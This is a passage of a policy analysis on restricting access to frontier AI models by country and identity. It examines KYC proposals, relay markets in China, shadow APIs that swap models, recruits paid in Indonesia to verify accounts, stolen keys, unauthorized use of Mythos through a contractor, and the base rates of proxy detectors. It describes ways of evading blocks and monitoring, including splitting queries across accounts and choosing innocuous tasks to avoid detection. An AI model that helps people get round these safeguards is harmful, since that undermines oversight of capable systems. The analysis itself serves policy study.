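Wide access helps defenders only if they repair the flaws they find. A hospital has to install every repair, often on old equipment that it cannot easily switch off, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. Ferren recognises part of the problem and wants the government to pay for security work that companies won't fund. His argument is much stronger for wide access to a model that finds and repairs flaws than for access to one that writes working attacks. Anthropic drew a similar line in September,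 when Fable 5.1 began searching for flaws for anyone but still refused to write exploits.

Restricting one more model accomplishes little if similar abilities are already widespread. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* suggests asking what a model adds to the tools an adversary already has. By this test, the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report would not justify a restriction, since weaker models found them too. A new ability that no other model had could justify one, and officials thought they were dealing with such an ability.

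### Identity checks for ordinary users

A nationality rule would require every user to prove their identity, and lawmakers may want such proof for other reasons too. In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued against know-your-customer (KYC) laws, which would force AI companies to identify and monitor their customers as banks do. Cato breaks the argument for these laws into eight premises.

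Americans are generally free to do business, and companies decide what records to keep. Cato accepts this premise, which means the government has to justify any exception.

Some kinds of transaction carry a higher risk of crime. Cato describes a hypothetical law requiring laboratories to ask all customers doing "cyber-related" work how many accounts they need and why, and to keep logs for at least 30 days. It might cover penetration testing, vulnerability research and even routine patching. Laboratories that feared penalties would flag every borderline case, and some companies would avoid security work altogether. A narrower law that covered only requests for working exploits could avoid much of this.

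**No other remedy would be adequate.** Cato wants the government to try heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger security practices first. These might work against criminals at home but look weak against hackers abroad, and Cato itself says that an American subpoena carries little weight in some countries.

Cato uses banking to dispute the claim that more information about customers leads to better enforcement. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, American banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000 and identify the person making it and anyone that person is acting for. Cato says that in a single year compliance cost $59 billion, and the system produced 28 million reports but only 275 Internal Revenue Service investigations, about one per 100,000 reports. Congress told the Treasury in 1994 to cut the reports by at least 30%, and found in 2001 that their volume was again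 interfering with law enforcement.

These figures seriously weaken the defense of identity checks on the grounds that banks already do them. They do not show that the checks are useless, because they leave out money launderers deterred by the paperwork and cases brought by other agencies. The digital rights activist John Gilmore makes a more basic objection in *People vs AI* (Gilmore, 2025). He writes that banks had always checked customers as much as their business required, and that the government imposed KYC rules largely to avoid the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. On this view, people being used to the rules is no reason to extend them.

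Cato describes two people who ask a model to map a hospital network's exposed services. One works for the hospital and the other for a ransomware gang, but their prompts are identical. If the laboratory asks what they are doing, the criminal will lie. Criminals can also split a task across several accounts or use a model on their own hardware, much as people split cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. This is a good objection to relying on what customers say about themselves. But identical prompts are also a reason to vet people, because a laboratory could ask the hospital whether it hired the tester.

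A company may collect too much data about its customers or misuse what it collects. Logs of security work might reveal which of a customer's clients have unrepaired flaws, and logs from thousands of customers would give an intruder a list of targets. Cato also fears for free speech, since journalists and researchers may stop asking how attacks work if the government can review their questions. Mondaq's *Defending Human Agency In The Age Of Agentic AI* adds that people write to chatbots almost as they think, and that courts can obtain the records. It proposes using technical means to separate prompts from users' identities, so that no company holds both.

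Anthropic already keeps Fable 5 prompts for 30 days, and most paying users have given a name and a payment card. An identity check makes it harder to deny having written a prompt, which is useful to investigators and worrying for journalists. Storing identity records separately from prompts would protect journalists but also make misuse harder to trace. A short legal limit on how long companies keep the logs would reduce the danger to journalists but not remove it.

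Cato disputes the premises that detecting a crime leads to enforcement and that enforcement serves the public. It argues that agencies short of money and staff may avoid difficult foreign cases and pursue start-ups instead, which would strengthen the largest AI companies. These are predictions, since no such law exists for AI users.

Cato does consider it sensible for a laboratory to know exactly who the few partners are that get early access to its most capable systems. This is close to what Anthropic does with Mythos. Cato objects mainly to extending such checks to millions of ordinary users.

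### Open to allies or open to everyone

Few critics of the June order would go as far as Graylin and Rosenwasser, who want American models to stay "open to the world". Ferren wants allies to have reliable access, but also wants Commerce to close the loopholes that let Chinese companies get advanced American chips. Chatham House objects to shutting out allied governments and safety institutes, and proposes layered controls aimed at adversaries.

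A supporter of exclusion could therefore offer to exempt allies. Lutnick showed on 26 June that he could do this quickly, when he let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 with their foreign staff. But CEPA warns that access would then become a privilege that Washington can grant or remove at will, leaving allies to compete for a place on the list. The British institute's experience in September gives this worry some basis. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described confusion over the government's trusted partner programme within the United States too. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for partners to help set the standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

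The effect of an exemption would also depend on whether it was based on citizenship or location. If Washington exempted Canadian citizens but not Iranian ones, Anthropic would still have to check every user's nationality, and an Iranian engineer living in Toronto would lose access. If it exempted everyone in Canada, Anthropic would only have to check location, and the engineer could keep working. An exemption based on location would give allies most of what they asked for in June, provided that Washington published the list of countries and gave notice before changing it.

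## How much use gets past country blocks

Supporters of exclusion, vetting and open access agree that people in barred countries still use American models, but disagree about how much. Nobody has a direct count, because a provider sees only the relay that forwards a request, and customers who break the terms of service have no reason to report themselves. Researchers have had to infer the amount from the wording of scientific papers, the code published with them, the servers that carry the traffic and the prices that resellers charge.

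### ChatGPT in scientific papers

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, new users needed an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country. OpenAI's list excluded China, Russia and Iran, and the Chinese government added its own restrictions. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) studied preprints (papers posted online before journal review) to find out whether scientists in barred countries used ChatGPT less than scientists elsewhere.

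Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". Bao and colleagues had ChatGPT polish scientific abstracts from before it existed, then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. On abstracts it had not seen, the classifier was right about 97% of the time in biology and medicine and about 94% of the time on arXiv, a server used mostly for physics, mathematics and computer science. Among 70 papers whose authors had declared that they used AI, it missed about 1%, while GPTZero, a commercial detector, missed three-quarters.

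They then ran the classifier on about 340,000 preprints posted between 2019 and March 2024. Nobody could have used ChatGPT before its launch, so almost every paper flagged from before then must have been flagged by mistake. The classifier flagged between 2.0% and 4.5% of these older papers, depending on the server and the group of countries. In biology and medicine, mistakes were about equally common for barred and permitted countries. On arXiv they were rarer for barred countries (2.77%) than for permitted ones (4.45%), so errors of this kind can't explain why barred countries later showed more use.

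By August 2023 the classifier flagged about 12.6% of all new preprints. Allowing for its mistakes, the true share was probably 10% or 11%. The classifier flagged 22.29% of papers from China and 11.07% of papers from countries with legal access. The date matters because Baidu opened Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese rival, to the general public only at the end of that month.

Bao and colleagues summarise the gap between barred and permitted countries as "7.7% higher usage" in barred countries, but they mean percentage points. An increase of 7.7 percent on a base of about 11% would be less than one additional paper in a hundred. After adjusting for subject and month, they found that use in barred countries was 7.9 points higher in biology and medicine and 2.2 points higher on arXiv. The 7.7 figure therefore describes biology and medicine much better than arXiv.

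This gap took time to appear. ChatGPT was the only major public chatbot until 5 February 2023, so its first ten weeks show most clearly who was using it. In biology and medicine, use did not differ between barred and permitted countries. On arXiv, use was 2.1 points lower in barred countries, which could be chance. When the researchers sorted papers by the first or last author's country, instead of requiring every author to be in a barred one, the arXiv gap grew to 2.5 or 2.9 points, which is unlikely to be chance. This could reflect a block that worked briefly, but most of the difference may be an artefact, because even before ChatGPT existed the classifier wrongly flagged papers from barred countries 1.7 points less often.

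### What the preprints can't show

Bao and colleagues conclude that the restrictions were ineffective in science, but their data show only that the restrictions did not push use below the level in permitted countries. Measuring the block's effect would require knowing how much Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT without it. Suppose they would have used it in 35% of their papers. A block that let through 22% would then have stopped more than a third of the use, even though Chinese use was still double that of permitted countries. Such high demand is plausible because scientists who must publish in a foreign language gain more from a writing tool.

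The researchers tried to avoid this problem by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. Use was again 2.2 points higher where OpenAI barred it, with no clear difference in the first ten weeks. This makes a large hidden effect less likely but doesn't rule one out, because Chinese and South Korean scientists may differ in many ways, including how much pressure they face to publish in English.

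A better test would compare use in one country before and after its block was lifted. Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Vietnam all gained access during 2023, but nearly all the preprints from barred countries came from China, Russia and Iran, which stayed barred throughout. Italy produces plenty of papers, but its ban lasted only four weeks.

The classifier also picks up very light use. Polishing an abstract can take a single request, which a scientist could make from a borrowed account, and the classifier would count her the same as a colleague who used ChatGPT all day. A block that made access expensive and unreliable might cut heavy use while barely affecting light use, and copying a model takes far more requests than polishing an abstract. Scientists may also be better than most people at finding workarounds, as Bao and colleagues acknowledge, and some may have used other models.

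The study is also old. It covers a model no longer considered powerful and a block based on internet addresses and phone numbers. Anthropic's ownership rule and identity checks came later, as did the large market in workarounds, which Bao and colleagues could describe only from news reports.

### Counting the relays

People in barred countries can now pay a relay to forward their requests through its own accounts, which is simpler than setting up a foreign account. Two figures for the number of relays, roughly 10,800 and more than 80,000, circulated in September 2026. Both come from the security firm Team Cymru.

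Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that the firm confirmed 10,867 relays during eight days of scanning, and that its total later passed 80,000. The smaller number is better documented because the firm published a breakdown of those servers. The increase doesn't show that the trade grew sevenfold, since the researchers kept searching and presumably found relays that had existed during the first scan.

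The relays are hard to block as a group because they were spread across 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. Nearly all ran one of two free programs by the same developer. The newer program's page lists 26 commercial sponsors. Fifteen of them sell access to AI models through relays, and two sell accounts.

Neither figure measures how many people use relays. One server may serve only the programmer who built it to keep her work away from resellers, while another may have thousands of users. Some servers may have nothing to do with country blocks. Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, notes that companies run similar software to store repeated queries and save money, and that criminals use relays to hide hacked accounts. Team Cymru's researchers examined a sample of 100 servers and found that they carried traffic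 mostly from China to Western AI services.

Traffic gives a rough idea of the number of users. In one cluster of 304 relays hosted in the United States, Team Cymru saw more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connect over eight days in late August, or about 13 per relay. At that rate, the relays in the first count would have about 140,000 addresses connecting to them, and 80,000 relays would have about a million. These totals are uncertain because one address can use several relays or be shared by a whole office, and nobody knows whether this cluster was typical.

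The same 4,000 addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. Only 17 of the relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, and they uploaded about 81 gigabytes, under 1% of what the Chinese users sent to the cluster. The rest of the traffic may have gone to other American companies, cloud platforms or further relays.

Those 17 relays sent Anthropic 58 times as much data as they got back. Team Cymru thinks this could fit large-scale automated querying, but its researchers could not read the prompts or answers and did not claim to have found distillation. Ordinary programming would look similar, because a coding assistant typically resends the code and earlier conversation to the model at every step and may get back only a few lines. Someone collecting answers to train a model would have reason to ask for longer ones.

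### Who supplies the accounts and who uses them

The fullest account of the trade is *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026) by Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab. It draws on public posts, informal conversations and desk research. Qian had no sales records, so she can describe how the trade works better than how big it is.

Qian divides the trade into three layers. Account merchants register or buy accounts in bulk, with help from people who sell foreign phone numbers, arrange overseas payment or, according to Qian, recruit strangers abroad to pass identity checks. Relay operators pool the accounts, forward customers' requests and replace accounts as providers close them. The third layer is the customers, who include individual programmers, companies that use the models internally or build them into products, and smaller resellers.

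Hardly anyone works in all three layers, which makes the trade resilient. If Anthropic bans every account a relay holds, the merchants can supply more. If a relay shuts down, its customers and suppliers can move to another. The provider can't trace those customers because it only saw the relay.

The number of proxy accounts is a poor measure of how many people are copying models. In April 2026 a White House memo accused Chinese entities of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models on an industrial scale. Qian replies that professors, students, programmers and hobbyists buy from the same kind of relay, and most of them just want a better tool. Anthropic also counts fraudulent accounts, including more than 3,500 that it linked to an Alibaba campaign, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).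 When a laboratory buys access from a shared relay, the provider sees the laboratory's requests mixed with those of people who have never trained a model. Qian's point does not refute Anthropic's accusation, since a laboratory can hide among these other users.

### Why a relay can undercut the company that made the model

Relays typically charge less than the official price, even though a block should make a product more expensive for the people it shuts out. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Qian found that relays usually sell a dollar's worth of tokens for one yuan, or about 14 cents. She puts typical prices 70% to 90% below the official ones.

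*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026), a separate price survey of 49 relays for the security vendor Vectoral, found even larger discounts. The ten cheapest relays had median discounts of 94.1% to 97.8%. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. That is 0.13 yuan for each dollar of usage, though Lenhard mistakenly describes it as 13 cents of usage for each dollar spent.

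Relays with a better reputation charge more. According to an online forum post, *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, the most reputable relays charge $7.50 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8, while GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model, costs $4.20. The writer argues that GLM-5.2 still struggles to compete. If so, many buyers want Claude for its quality and would pay extra for it.

Qian explains the discounts with a phrase Chinese developers use, "one fish, three meals", meaning that a relay earns money from the same customer in three ways.

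The relay gets its access cheaply and charges a markup. Merchants collect free trial credit, resell other people's unused allowances and exploit discounts meant for schools or companies. They also split flat-rate subscriptions. If a $200 monthly plan allows use that would cost $2,000 at the official price per token, a relay that divides the plan among several customers at 80% off collects $400 and makes $200. At 90% off it breaks even. Some accounts are bought with stolen cards and cost the merchant almost nothing, but Qian could not establish how many.

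The relay can also cheat by sending a request to a cheaper model and labeling the answer as the expensive one, or by billing for more tokens than the customer needed. Some of the extra tokens come from how relays work. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, but a relay that keeps switching accounts loses that saving, so the customer pays full price for the same text repeatedly. This makes the real discount smaller than the advertised one.

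The third source of income is the customer's data. Every prompt and answer passes through the relay, and a programmer's records may contain working code, long chains of reasoning and corrections, which are useful for training another model. Several Chinese developers told Qian's readers, in effect, that operators offer cheap access mainly to get logs they can sell. Qian says that nobody has verified whether operators sell the logs systematically, although collections of Claude's reasoning from unclear sources circulate online. Her later claim that the data "demonstrably" enters downstream markets is stronger than her evidence supports.

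If proxy operators do sell logs, even harmless use could help others copy the model. A student in Wuhan who asks Claude to debug her homework would produce training data for whoever buys the logs, though her requests would not look like distillation.

### Which model the buyer gets

Some of this apparent leakage isn't real, because the relay may answer with another model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany tested this in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026). They call relays "shadow APIs" and count only services that sell access through their own accounts without disclosing where requests go.

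The researchers started with papers accepted at two leading AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that published their code and used hosted language models, 21 had connected to at least one relay. The researchers then searched for other code that used the same addresses and found 17 relay services in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Most of the papers' authors worked at institutions in places such as China where providers restrict access. This method finds only papers whose published code includes a relay's address, so the true number is probably higher.

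Zhang and colleagues bought access to eight models from each of three services, out of the 17, for a total of 24 endpoints (one model at one service). They sent each endpoint a set of questions meant to bring out a model's habits and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints, or 45.83%, failed this fingerprint test because their answers best matched a different model. Another three, or 12.5%, matched the right model but differed substantially from it.

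The headline figure mixes several kinds of failure, and six of the 24 endpoints sold models from DeepSeek, which needs no relay to reach Chinese users. The detailed results separate them:

| Company whose model the relay sold | Endpoints | Matched the model sold | Matched another model from the same company | Matched another company's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Google | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
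| DeepSeek | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Of the 18 endpoints that sold American models, 15 seem to have delivered one. Four of those delivered a different model from the same company, but it was larger or newer than the one ordered, so the substitution did little to restrict access. The other three endpoints matched small Chinese models that anyone can download. Two of these were sold as GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model in the test, so a buyer who wanted GPT-5 had a one in three chance of getting it.

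A customer might not notice that a relay has substituted a different model. One relay sold GPT-4o-mini but seemed to deliver Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model. On a set of hard science questions, the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.61% and Qwen scored 42.93%. The difference became obvious only on a mathematics competition, where GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44% and Qwen scored 3.33%.

Even the right model can perform badly through a relay. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through each of the three relays, although the fingerprint test had identified the model correctly at all three. Zhang and colleagues can't say why the scores fell. The fingerprint results are evidence against a swapped model in this case, though Qian cites the drop as evidence of swapping. Qian also says that the researchers audited 17 services,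 but they tested three.

Weaker answers could also hinder an attacker. Zhang and colleagues tried a known jailbreak on Gemini-2.5-flash and had another model score how harmful the answers were. On one set of requests, answers from Google's own service scored 0.90 and answers from the relays scored about 0.67, so the relays still gave a lot of harmful help.

The fingerprint test is fairly reliable. In a trial with six endpoints whose models the researchers knew, it wrongly flagged unswapped models 3% of the time and missed 5% of swaps. That trial copied the kinds of swap they had already found, so other kinds might be harder to catch. The larger uncertainty is how far the results extend, because Zhang and colleagues don't apply them to the other 14 services, a relay can change its models at any time, and none of the eight models came from Anthropic, whose Claude models are central to the trade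 that Qian describes.

There is less evidence about the strongest models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one of its cases, a distillation campaign, involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model. This is weak evidence of how much ordinary use of Fable got past country blocks, because the report describes selected cases and Fable 5 had been on general sale for only about two months by the end of August.

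### Use that no relay count includes

Model swapping inflates the relay figures, but the figures also leave out several routes, the most direct of which is a VPN. Qian mentions in her acknowledgements that she can still reach Claude from mainland China through one without setting off an identity check.

The count may also miss some relays. Two programs dominate Team Cymru's first count, but 11 of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified used a different family of free software. Either that software has become rare or the scan mostly missed it.

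Large companies may not need a relay. The lawful sales to Chinese firms' Singapore subsidiaries don't go through one, and the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* notes that Google also permits its services in Hong Kong. This use breaks none of the sellers' rules, so it isn't leakage in the usual sense, though supporters of exclusion would still count it.

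Qian also points out that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026. She evidently suspects that many of these users are really in China. Some probably are, but Singapore is also a rich city with many banks and technology firms, and we can't tell from this figure how many of the users are in China.

Payment records have similar gaps. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) examines how cryptocurrency helps the trade, but Qian's customers pay in yuan through ordinary Chinese payment apps, which leave no record on a blockchain.

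### China's campaign against relays

The Chinese government has its own concerns about the trade. On 8 June 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, warned developers about relays for foreign models. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, reports that the ministry raised concerns about privacy breaches and illegal trading in data. According to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*, the ministry also complained of weak encryption, swapped models and operators who might keep users' data, and warned that relays could enable espionage. Much of this agrees with what Qian and Zhang and colleagues had found.

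Two weeks later the state-run China News Service carried a report, 中新网's *AI中转站，面临整治“风暴* (2026), whose headline announced that relays faced a clean-up "storm".

China could already crack down on relays under existing law. Its registration rules for AI services apply to them, and only one of the 17 relays in the German audit had a valid corporate registration. Qian wrote in May that the government was not especially motivated to stop developers from using American models, and that small relays usually went unpunished while larger ones faced more risk.

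If that changes, Chinese enforcement could do more to reduce this use than anything Anthropic has tried. Anthropic can close an account but can't reach the person who sold access to it, whereas the Chinese police can reach a seller who takes yuan through a Chinese payment app. But Beijing also has reasons to hold back, because Chinese programmers benefit from better tools and Chinese laboratories may benefit from the logs.

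The trade continued after the warning. Team Cymru recorded its 4,000 Chinese and Hong Kong addresses in late August, more than two months later. Without a similar count from before June, nobody can tell whether the campaign reduced the trade.

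## Foreign users acting through citizens and other permitted people

Every relay runs on accounts that somebody in a permitted country opened, lent or lost. Even if China shut down all the relays, a person in a barred country could still arrange access directly with a permitted user. A nationality rule leaves this weakness in place but narrows the pool of possible go-betweens from anyone in a permitted country to anyone who counts as American.

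### The proxy-user argument

The argument that a rule admitting citizens also admits anyone a citizen acts for has four premises:

1. From an identity check, a provider learns who holds an account. It does not learn who thought of the questions or who receives the answers.
2. The account holder can pass questions and answers along at almost no cost, without the provider seeing it.
3. One permitted person who is willing, deceived or robbed is enough for the adversary's purpose.
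4. Among millions of permitted people, an adversary can find such a person at a price worth paying.

If all four hold, foreign users could still get access through permitted people even if the check never mistook a foreigner for a citizen. Better document scanners would stop forgers, but not an engineer in Ohio who has a genuine passport and emails Claude's answers to a client abroad. The conclusion is only that a determined adversary can get in, not that everyone can or that it will be cheap.

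Simple probability supports the fourth premise. If each of n permitted people has the same small chance q of becoming a proxy, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose q is one in 10,000. The chance is about 1% among 100 people, 33% among 4,000 and over 99.99% among 100,000. The formula leaves out the effort of finding the right person, but recruiters can advertise and wait for replies.

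Few people dispute that an identity check establishes only who someone is, so replies to the argument challenge its other premises. Companies that monitor behaviour across accounts, or share what they find, are trying to detect users who pass answers on. Tracing payments and prosecuting resellers should make willing proxies harder to find and more expensive to hire, and limiting access to a small vetted group leaves fewer people to recruit. Some also argue that one proxy is often not enough, at least for a laboratory that wants to copy a model.

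### People paid to open accounts

In November 2026, sellers working for Chinese customers were paying people in Indonesia, where Anthropic offers Claude, to open and verify accounts. Francis Cheng, a technology journalist in Hong Kong, investigated the trade for the newsletter ChinaTalk. One seller had posted a video about riding 1,500 km to collect accounts, and Cheng matched a shot in it to a river bend in East Java.

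A 24-year-old woman whom Cheng calls Victoria answered an offer on X. She opened an account and bought a subscription using an email address and payment card from brokers she never met. She earned 16,000 rupiah, about a dollar, which she estimated at 3% of her monthly income. Azwa, a university student, invited about 20 others. For each job a recruit finished, Azwa received 20,000 rupiah and the recruit received 30,000. Neither woman knew who would use the accounts. Bagong Suyanto, an Indonesian sociologist, told Cheng that people doing informal work rarely ask: "Who pays doesn't matter, especially when it's just a small amount."

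These recruits live in a permitted country and can show their own faces and documents. Azwa said that a face check appeared on some devices and that the job ended if the recruit failed it. Cheng could not say how often that happened, but even a flawless check would have passed a recruit who used her own identity card.

Cheng's interviews with the recruits are much better evidence of this practice than the informal conversations Qian relied on. They also make one of Qian's warnings more concrete, since a broker who has a recruit's face and identity documents could reuse them to open fraudulent bank accounts in her name.

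The trade in verified AI accounts grew out of an older trade in verified accounts for cryptocurrency exchanges. In 2019 an investor in Beijing paid 600 yuan, about $90, for someone else's identity documents to get into a token sale on one exchange. By 2024 recruiters in Indonesian Facebook groups were offering people less than $2 to verify an account on another. Cheng calls this a fall of about 98%, but he is comparing what a buyer paid with what a worker received. He also quotes a man who travelled with one group of sellers as saying that "they" had been in the same village the year before, verifying accounts for a crypto exchange. Sellers therefore already had a way around Anthropic's identity check when it was introduced in April 2026.

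Siberaman, an Indonesian publication, had counted 28 listings from 16 online sellers for help with Claude's checks by 8 November. Prices started at 65 yuan, about $10. If the labour costs a broker about $3, as in Azwa's jobs, the margin can cover quite a few failed attempts.

Buyers can lose accounts to bans. Xiaopai Liu, whose company runs an AI image generator, told Cheng that he had lost nearly 20 Claude accounts and for a time replaced each one. One seller warned that Anthropic could ban an account as soon as it passed verification, and offered no refund. So Anthropic seems to catch some accounts by other means after they pass.

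Foreign users can also act through companies. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* reports a claim that resellers have set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business agreements with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud division. DT Next, an Indian newspaper, got the claim from a South Korean one. If the claim is accurate, it further weakens a nationality rule, because the export regulations' definition of a foreign person does not include a company incorporated in the United States. Anthropic's ownership rule prohibits such a company from using its models, but Anthropic could enforce the rule only if it found out who was behind the company.

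Other figures about the trade deserve caution. DT Next repeats that six of 30 companies in a Beijing office building resell AI access. That figure comes from The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, which attributes it to one occupant of the building. DT Next also says there are reportedly tens of thousands of such businesses nationwide, but does not explain how they were counted.

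A rule that admitted only Americans would shut out Victoria and Azwa. Brokers would then need Americans, few of whom would do the work for a dollar.

### Stolen credentials

An adversary can also use an account without the owner's consent. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had gathered customers' access keys to its Azure OpenAI service, including keys belonging to American companies. The group resold access to people who used it to make forbidden content, including sexual images of celebrities. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

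OpenAI does not offer its own products in Iran, but the defendant there could reach its models because the requests appeared to come from paying customers. Even if Microsoft had verified the nationality of all those customers, it would not have affected the group, because the customers were who they said they were.

Stolen access may be easier to stop than bought access because the victim receives the bill and wants the theft stopped. Okta, which sells login software, contacted a criminal who was selling accounts with an AI video service. He argued that an account created for the buyer was better than a hacked one because the provider was more likely to shut down a hacked one. He had a history of cheating customers, so his claim is weak evidence, but his reasoning is plausible.

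Okta, which sells products for this purpose, recommends that providers replace permanent keys with credentials that expire quickly, so that a copied one soon stops working. This would not stop an account holder from forwarding the model's answers to a foreign user.

### A contractor inside Anthropic's supply chain

Some proxies already have lawful access but exceed its limits. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum were using Claude Mythos Preview, and had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. The report relies on one unnamed person, who supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration.

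That person had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them for that work. A data breach at Mercor, an AI training company, had revealed how Anthropic set up earlier models, and the group used this to guess where the new one was hosted. Bloomberg also reported that the group claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic confirmed the next day that it was investigating access through one of its suppliers, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. It said it had found no sign that the intrusion went beyond that supplier's systems. It does not appear to have published the investigation's outcome.

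Checking the nationality of the launch partners would not have prevented this, because the group gained access through a supplier. The contractor's permission was genuine but did not cover Mythos Preview. Anthropic would have done better to give each outside worker access only to named models.

Nobody has reported the group's nationality or linked it to a government, so the breach shows only a route that an adversary could take. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, a security chief at Contrast Security, who said the leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. His reasoning fits the probability formula. Lindner also speculated that if a random online group had got in, China must have done so already.

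To escape Anthropic's attention, the group avoided cybersecurity tasks and had the model build simple websites. An adversary could hide in the same way, but using Mythos only to build websites would give them little advantage over using a weaker model.

Another case involved a partner that Anthropic had chosen itself. According to two unnamed White House officials cited in The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos. Officials approved the list, then learned that about 50 other organisations already had access. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of having ties to China, and Anthropic quickly cut it off. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld any partner's name.

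The officials did not describe these ties or say that anyone in China had used the model. Semafor's report that the White House suspected a China-linked group of gaining access may refer to the same episode, but neither article names the group. Officials found the company by reading a list of about 160 names.

### The Americans who helped North Korean workers

None of these cases shows how easily a hostile state could recruit Americans. North Korea has recruited them on a large scale, for a scheme unrelated to AI models. It directs IT workers, many of them in China or Russia, to take remote jobs at Western companies under other people's names, and keeps most of their pay. The employer thinks it has hired an American and sends a work laptop to an American address, so the scheme needs someone there to receive the laptop and keep it running.

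Christina Chapman did this from her home in Arizona. A federal judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025, after she pleaded guilty to aggravated identity theft and to conspiracies to commit wire fraud and launder money. Prosecutors said the scheme used 68 stolen American identities, placed workers at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million.

In November 2025 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas by three other Americans who had let overseas workers use their own identities and had kept the laptops at home. Two of them also took drug tests for the workers. One of the three, a soldier at the time, received at least $51,000. The other two received at least $3,450 and $4,500.

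The men were doing far more than someone would have to do to lend out an AI account. If a few thousand dollars could buy that, a similar sum would probably buy the use of a verified account. So a nationality rule might raise the price of a proxy from a few dollars to a few thousand. That would deter a student in Wuhan, but a foreign intelligence service could easily afford it.

The scheme also suggests how hard proxies are to detect. Hundreds of companies missed the deception even though they interviewed the workers, paid them and supervised them for months. An AI provider usually sees only a customer's document, selfie and prompts.

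### Why a good detector would mostly flag honest users

Proxies are hard to find partly because they are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose a provider has verified 50 million users, 500 of whom are proxies. Its detector catches 95% of the proxies and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Proxies | 475 | 25 |
| Honest users | About 50,000 | About 49.95 million |

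Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct, and the detector misses 25 proxies. For half the flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 honest users.

Reviewing the flags would be feasible, since at 20 minutes each they would take about 16,800 hours, or a year's work for eight or nine people. But a reviewer might not be able to tell whether a user is a proxy even after reading the whole account. An engineer's questions about network software look the same whether she is working on her own product or forwarding the answers to a client abroad. If the provider suspended everyone flagged without review, it would remove about 105 honest customers for each proxy.

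Assuming that a detector catches 95% of proxies is also generous. To measure the rate, a provider would need a group of accounts it already knew were proxies, and those would mostly be the careless ones it had caught before.

The same detector works much better on a small group. Among 20,000 vetted users with five proxies, it would flag four or five of the proxies and about 20 honest people, so roughly one flag in five would be correct. The provider could then check all 25 or so flagged users by phoning their employers.

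Combining signals also helps. If the provider ran a second test on the flagged accounts, with the same error rates and with mistakes that were independent of the first test's, about 451 proxies and 50 honest users would remain flagged. Nine flags in ten would then be correct, but the number of missed proxies would rise from 25 to 49. In practice, the mistakes often occur together. A Canadian on holiday in Vietnam who uses a VPN may trigger the location, time zone and device checks at once.

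### Watching behaviour across accounts

Anthropic's Clio system looks for patterns across many conversations. According to Qian, it helped the company find and ban a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce search-engine spam. This is evidence that monitoring across accounts works when many accounts do the same thing. Qian argues that a careful attacker who divides a harmful inquiry among several accounts leaves a much fainter pattern. One citizen who asks ten questions for a friend leaves no pattern across accounts.

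Relays lie between these extremes. A provider can link hundreds of accounts that a seller opens with the same batch of cards and similar email addresses, but banning those accounts does not stop the seller from opening more.

A time zone alone is a crude signal that a user is in China, since Beijing shares its UTC offset with Singapore, Taiwan and Western Australia. Okta reports that Anthropic planned to drop its check for Asian time zones after developing other detection methods.

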